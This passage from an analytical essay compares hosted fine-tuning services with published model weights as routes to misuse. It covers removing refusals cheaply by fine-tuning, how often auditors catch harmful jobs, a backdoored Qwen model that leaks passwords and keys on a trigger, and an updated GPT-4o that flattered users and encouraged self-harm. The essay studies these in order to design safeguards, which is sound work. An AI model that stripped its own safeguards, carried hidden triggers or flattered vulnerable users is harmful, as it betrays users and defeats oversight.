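Hacking may be harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned release of its weights. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still beat its predecessor. No outsider has verified the scores, and they don't measure how quickly someone with the weights could restore the missing skill.

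Computing power is probably not the obstacle for a holder of the weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether collecting the data would be a serious barrier. A customer training GPT-4o on 300 million tokens would pay $7,500 at the $25 per million that OpenAI charged, which a determined group could afford. But the customer would also have to upload a very large amount of text about biological threats, which data screening is much more likely to catch than ten bad examples in an otherwise normal file.

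Screening customers' training files protects a hosted model better when the developer has also filtered its pre-training data. If the base model already has the dangerous knowledge, a small training file is enough to draw it out, and the customer gets nearly everything that a holder of the weights would.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take down the old one. That would make the faulty model harder to find but would not change the copies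 people had already downloaded.

A provider can delete a fine-tuned copy that it finds a criminal using, and can change its filters overnight for every customer. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to which safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people have the weights. Users of a downloaded model can install their own safeguards, and careful companies do, but a malicious user has no reason to.

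Published weights also let one person make a harmful copy of a model that everyone else can use. Suppose ten people each want such a copy. At a fine-tuning service, each of them has to get a job past the checks. If the service used Egler and colleagues' best auditor, which detected 56.2% of harmful jobs, about four would succeed, each with a copy tied to their own account. With published weights, only one of the ten has to succeed and post the result online. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already available to download.

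Anyone who can redistribute a model can also distribute it with hidden behaviour. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented processor to plant such behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a downloadable Alibaba model. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered a particular trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A customer of a closed service could train similar behaviour into a copy and offer it through an app, but could not publish the weights for others to install.

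A released model can also become more dangerous after its developer has finished testing it. Someone with the weights of a 2025 model can apply training methods that researchers invent in 2028. Casper and colleagues note that a few examples and longer reasoning have already pushed some models well beyond the abilities their developers advertised. A customer of a hosted service gets a new method only if the provider offers it, and only until the provider retires the model. The additional risk from an old downloadable model may still shrink over time, because people who want to misuse a model will usually prefer a newer one.

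A developer can withdraw a model only as long as its weights remain secret. If someone stole the weights of a hosted model, its developer would be in the same position as one who had published them. Redwood Research thinks the servers behind a fine-tuning service are much easier to protect than weights that many employees can open directly.

Honest users benefit from permanence too. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide for researchers, recommends downloadable models partly because others can obtain the fine-tuned version and reproduce the results. Studies that use OpenAI's fine-tuned models lack that advantage.

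### Services that fine-tune open models

Some companies rent out the computers and software for fine-tuning models that anyone can download. Thinking Machines does this with Tinker, and Together AI has several such services. Their customers get the convenience of a hosted service and can download the fine-tuned weights.

Tinker gives customers much more control over training than OpenAI does. According to Redwood Research, which had early access, the customer creates a LoRA correction to a model on Tinker's servers, then sends text and a formula for scoring the model's output, and the servers calculate how the correction should change. The customer decides when to apply the changes, can query the altered model at any point, and can download the correction at the end. Most of the usual training methods, including reinforcement learning, can be run this way. Someone could in principle run a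 browser or a command line on their own computer, feed its results to the model and train on the outcome, as Wallace and colleagues did.

Tinker keeps the base weights on its servers, but this doesn't restrict a customer who can download the same base model elsewhere. A LoRA correction is useless without the base model, but the two together make a complete altered copy. If OpenAI let customers download their corrections to GPT-4.1, they could do very little with them, because the base weights are secret.

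Together AI's managed service runs standard training methods on a customer's file. The company also offers a more flexible option, for which *Together Post-Training* advertises that "You write the training loop" and that customers own the resulting models. According to *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, a customer can run the finished model on Together's machines or download it as a standalone file. Together can monitor use on its own machines but not use of a downloaded model.

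Letting customers write the training formula also makes several of the defences described earlier hard to apply, because they depend on terms the provider adds to the formula, and a customer who writes it can leave them out. The provider can still examine the customer's text, but it arrives in batches during training, so there may be no complete file to check beforehand.

Strict screening would achieve less at Tinker than at OpenAI. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face and that customers can fine-tune the same model on Tinker. Someone whose job Tinker refuses can download Inkling, rent a computer and run the same training. Thinking Machines argues that fine-tuning services carry less risk than releasing weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. That holds for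 a model whose weights stay secret, but someone whose Tinker account is closed loses only the convenience of the service and can still fine-tune Inkling elsewhere.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both downloaded weights and use through Tinker, where the company's service terms also apply. The policy forbids, among other things, making cyberweapons and helping to create biological weapons. It is a contract, so it gives the company grounds to act against a customer it catches breaking the rules. The company can look for violations on its own servers, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

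Screening still has some value for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, compared with 7 gigabytes for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Few people could run it at home, let alone train it. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears as soon as someone with enough machines offers a stripped version to the public. Until then, a small group that wants to alter such a model must rent machines or use a service like Together's. A refusal could mean weeks of extra work and a good deal of expense, unless a competing service accepted the job.

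## Is hosted fine-tuning a middle ground?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by an international panel of experts, lists seven ways to share a model, from keeping it entirely private to publishing the weights, data and code without restrictions. Fine-tuning through an API is fourth, directly before publishing the weights. The report classes it as a closed option and gives GPT-5 as its example, although OpenAI never let the general public fine-tune that model.

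Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a middle ground in access, but not necessarily in risk. People have judged its risk differently depending on what they compare it with.

### From removable refusals to "the same risks"

When Stanford HAI published its brief in January 2024, policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on the release of open models. Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and their five co-authors argued that such limits would miss part of the problem, because customers could fine-tune most closed models too. Their argument was especially strong against OpenAI's claim that a model like GPT-3.5 was not high-risk if its provider ruled out dangerous uses, checked for misuse and took reasonable precautions. Refusals were a weak precaution if a customer could remove them through fine-tuning for 20 cents.

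The brief first calls closed models with fine-tuning "much closer" to open ones in risk, then "similar", and finally subject to "the same risks". The experiments support the first claim. They measured how many harmful requests an altered copy would answer, and the closed model was no safer than the open one by that measure. But a published model is also risky because people can share it, run it without filters and keep it forever, and no customer could do all of that with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

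A safeguard that often fails can still prevent a good deal of harm. Egler and colleagues' best auditor, for example, would have caught about six in ten harmful fine-tuning jobs. Stanford HAI reasoned that open and closed models are on "a relatively even playing field" because no safeguard against harmful fine-tuning is foolproof, but that conclusion does not follow.

Of the five possible safeguards the brief lists, a developer can apply two before publishing a model's weights: filtering the original training data and making the model hard to retrain for harmful uses. The other three are screening customers' files, filtering the model's answers and repeating the safety training after each fine-tuning job. Only a provider that runs the model can impose these on every customer. Stanford HAI conceded that closed models might suit safeguards better in future, though with some loss of privacy.

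The brief's policy advice was to focus more on how people use models than on whether the models are open or closed. This makes sense for laws against fraud, which can apply wherever the fraudster's model came from. But overseeing use requires being able to see it. The provider of a hosted model can do so, while a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. The advice therefore depends on a difference between open and closed models that the brief plays down.

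Other writers overstate the difference. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, describes removing refusals as "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public", but the studies it cites do not show that it is far cheaper. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Zhan and colleagues put the cost for GPT-4 at under $245, over half of it wages for the people who wrote requests. Getting past a hosted service's checks may add to the cost, but neither figure measures that.

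The point about irreversibility is sound, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes open models as having "no undo button".

### What a provider keeps by keeping the weights

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should think about more than which information to publish, because they can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for anything dangerous.

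Publishing only part of a model does not achieve the same thing as hosted fine-tuning. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published it without the code needed to generate replies. Users who respected the restriction could not use it to chat, while others could find replacement code online.

Shevlane distinguished controls on use from controls on modification. Use controls include refusals trained into the model and outside rules on who may have an account, for what purpose, and how many requests they may send. Modification controls stop people from altering the model to escape the use controls. When he wrote, OpenAI was planning to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3, and he suggested that a developer could vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds.

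The later experiments tested that suggestion. When a customer fine-tunes away a model's refusals, the provider has accepted the change that removes this use control and carried it out on its own machines. A fine-tuning service therefore offers structured access, in Shevlane's sense, only to the extent that its vetting works. The rules outside the model still apply to the altered copy.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wrote that when users fine-tune a model through an API, the developer's monitoring "may go some way" towards limiting the harm from altered models, whereas a developer that has published the weights has no recourse.

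How much of a middle ground hosted fine-tuning offers depends on whether the monitoring works. Of the ten people in the earlier example who each want a harmful copy, an average of 4.38 would get past Egler and colleagues' best auditor. The table shows how many harmful answers they would get in total.

| Form of access | Each person wants 5,000 answers | Each person wants 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
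| Published weights | 50,000 | 500 |
| Service with audits but no effective monitoring | 21,900 | 219 |
| Service with audits that also stops each copy after 100 harmful answers | 438 | 219 |

For someone who needs thousands of answers, most of the advantage of a hosted service comes from monitoring, without which the service only roughly halves the number of answers. For someone who needs 50, the monitoring in this example comes too late to matter. Seger and colleagues point out that a few answers may be enough in some fields, for instance if an attacker needs only one critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure. The first row is also too low, because any of the ten could give an altered model to other people.

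The case for structured access therefore assumes that providers can recognise harmful use and that they look for it. The evidence that they can recognise it is weak, since OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool flagged about one in ten answers from a harmful fine-tuned copy. Providers may also look less closely at some customers, who can switch off filters or get approval for reduced logging. Providers' rules set out what they may do about an altered copy, but don't show that they have done it.

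Keeping the weights also concentrates power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) objects that closed developers alone decide what a model may do, while people with the weights can choose differently. Shevlane had already argued that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. His proposal would answer the objection only if such a body existed, and OpenAI's customers had no vote when the company decided to close its fine-tuning service.

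### The comparison with models anyone can download

Kapoor and colleagues ask what a published model adds to the risk that people already face from closed models, web searches and other tools. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who is behind it.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
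5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk assessment framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Its own analysis found little extra risk from open models that search software for flaws, but considerable extra risk from open image models, which people had already fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of real individuals. The paper also warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, citing Qi and colleagues' experiments.

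The same steps work for a hosted service. Suppose a gang wants a copy of GPT-4.1 to write letters for invoice fraud. The hosted copy would add little, because such fraud existed before language models, downloadable models can write a convincing letter, and a bank's checks on a changed account number work the same way whoever wrote the letter. It could add more for a group that wanted to break into networks with a model well ahead of anything it could download. A provider would also struggle to recognise that group because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, defenders also have legitimate reasons to search software for flaws.

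Open models now trail closed ones by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and by less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. GPT-4.1 was about 19 months older than OpenAI's current model in November 2026. If the lag is a full year, the best downloadable models at that time matched closed models from late 2025. Those closed models were about seven months newer than GPT-4.1 and about three months newer than GPT-5, which Microsoft offers for fine-tuning. Removing the refusals from either model would give a malicious customer no general ability that a downloaded model lacked.

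This estimate is based on average scores across many tests, and the gap can be wider in a particular field. In the government evaluation, the downloadable model Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack that the best American systems nearly finished.

Marginal risk is an argument for hosting old models and against hosting the newest ones. If a provider waited until open models had caught up, the marginal risk would be close to zero, but customers could then download an equally good model and keep it.

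The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out another weakness of marginal risk. If every release is judged against the one before it, many small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. The comparison can also become circular. A company that publishes weights can point out that customers can already alter closed models, and a company that sells fine-tuning can point out that people can already download open ones. Both could be right while open and closed models became steadily more dangerous. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and comparing every release with that. It adds that better defences in society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

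### How governments treat fine-tuning services

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded from an analysis of marginal risk that the government should not restrict open models, according to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA still recommended that officials monitor open models, including by measuring how long they take to match closed ones, and keep restrictions available as an option, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

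The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report cites Zhan and colleagues' work on GPT-4 as proof that people can remove a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API. It adds that a provider can respond by moderating the data and mixing in safety examples, which do not work reliably once the weights are public. These remedies are partial, as Qi and colleagues' test of safety examples showed. NTIA was appropriately cautious in concluding that the protections available to closed models "might" make a significant difference.

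Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider and must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. These duties also apply to hosted models, because the European Commission's guidelines (2025) count offering a model through an API as putting it on the market, just like offering a download. Providers of models under free and open-source licences can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk". This category broadly covers the most capable models, whose providers must also assess and reduce that risk.

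The Commission does not accept safeguards as proof that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, so a company cannot exempt such a model from the strictest rules by pointing to refusals that its customers might remove. That rules out, for these models, the kind of argument OpenAI had made about GPT-3.5, although OpenAI was discussing a different legal category, high-risk AI.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission suggests, as a guide, that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer who cannot find out or estimate how much was used to train the original instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³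 for other models.

Hardly any fine-tuning job comes near the one-third threshold. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a customer fine-tuning a model trained on three trillion tokens would need about one trillion to reach it. Ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, come to 25,000 tokens. That is 40 million times fewer, but it can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold is a reasonable measure of new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor measure of lost safeguards. The Commission calls it indicative, so a regulator could perhaps argue that a small job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission also admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it may change its approach.

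The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the last models on its fine-tuning service, more than six months before that deadline.

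The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers of models with systemic risk to adopting a safety and security framework that sets out how they will keep those risks acceptable. It also commits them to recognising that they should evaluate a model throughout its life and keep checking whether their safeguards work. For a company that sells fine-tuning, this should mean testing its filters on altered copies as well as on the original model.

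The code lists phased access as an example of a safeguard. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as starting with registered API users and opening access further once monitoring has gone well. A developer could similarly offer a fine-tuning service as a trial before publishing the weights. But people who intend to misuse a model may avoid a service that logs their requests, so there could be less misuse during the trial than after the weights are released.

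Developers' own frameworks could also cover modified versions of their models. OpenAI applied its framework to a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss before publishing the weights, and a developer that sells fine-tuning has a similar reason to evaluate the models its customers could produce.

### Who answers for a customer's copy

Regulators would usually look first to the company that made the base model, since few customers count as providers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, both the original provider and an organisation that modifies the model for its own purposes may have duties, but the modifying organisation's duties cover only its changes, such as the new training data.

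Hosted fine-tuning also raises the question of who modified the model. A customer supplies the examples, while OpenAI or Microsoft runs the training and holds the resulting model. The European Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in answering this question, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. Judged by that factor alone, the company running the service would be the modifier, and the customer would not become a provider however much training it paid for. The Commission wants regulators to decide case by case.

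These duties do not settle who pays an injured person, which depends on national liability law and the contracts between the companies. Suppose a school's chatbot stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning and gives a pupil dangerous advice. The school might blame the firm that built the chatbot, and the firm might blame the provider because the chatbot had passed the provider's pre-deployment test. The provider could reply that the firm chose the data and should have tested the result. Stanford HAI warned that customers who rely on the base model's safety could end up liable, and recommended telling them that this safety may not survive fine-tuning. Such a warning is easy to give, though it might also help the provider shift the blame.

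Responsibility for published models is even less clear, and Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing it between developer and user. A hosted service should at least have a training file, a test result and perhaps logs to show what happened. Those records could also count against the provider, because a company that ignored warning signs is in a worse position than one that never looked. Without a legal duty to monitor, a cautious legal department might prefer to collect less.

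### What a real middle ground would take, and what it would cost

A fine-tuning service needs to know who its customers are to be safer in practice than published weights, though identity checks turn away some independent researchers and people who cannot easily prove their identity. If each provider checks separately, someone rejected by one can try another. Shevlane suggested a shared organisation that would host many developers' models and decide who may use them, which would also help small developers that cannot afford their own checks. But this organisation would have great power over who gets to use AI, and a leak of its records would affect customers of every company involved.

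The provider also has to test each finished copy with questions that suit its training data. If each audit with all of Egler and colleagues' tools cost $10, and reviewers earning $100 an hour spent an hour on each of the 106 flagged jobs in the example of 10,000, the average would be about $11 per job. That is less than a tenth of the $120 average for Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs, but more than 50 times the price of a 20-cent job, so the provider would need a minimum charge. Delay and lost confidentiality are larger drawbacks.

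Monitoring has to stay on while a customer uses a fine-tuned copy. The provider could require a person to review what the copy would do before letting the customer switch off filters or have logs deleted immediately. This would burden customers with confidential data most, though OpenAI's proposed Private Safety Processing might reduce that burden if the company extended it to fine-tuned copies. The provider also has to know how well its filters work on answers from fine-tuned copies, which it could test by making harmful copies itself and filtering their answers. Researchers have made such copies for a few hundred dollars or less.

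Before offering a model for fine-tuning, the provider should test whether customers could push it past a fixed limit on acceptable risk. This test could require fewer resources than the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss, since customers can use only the methods and settings that the service offers. If a model failed, the provider would have to withhold it or restrict the training, and could lose customers to a less careful competitor.

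These measures would not persuade outsiders without figures. Besides reporting the copies it withdrew, a provider could publish how many jobs it received, how many it rejected and how often it reversed a rejection on appeal. These totals might embarrass the provider but would reveal little about its screening thresholds. Outside auditors could check them by submitting harmful and harmless jobs that the screening staff did not know about. Stanford HAI also asked for legal protection for researchers who test safeguards responsibly. Someone would have to approve those researchers, or a malicious customer could claim the same protection.

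These drawbacks are justified only for a model whose weights are secret and which is better than the models people can download. For an older or open model, a cheap test that warns honest customers when their fine-tuned copy no longer refuses harmful requests would provide most of the benefit.
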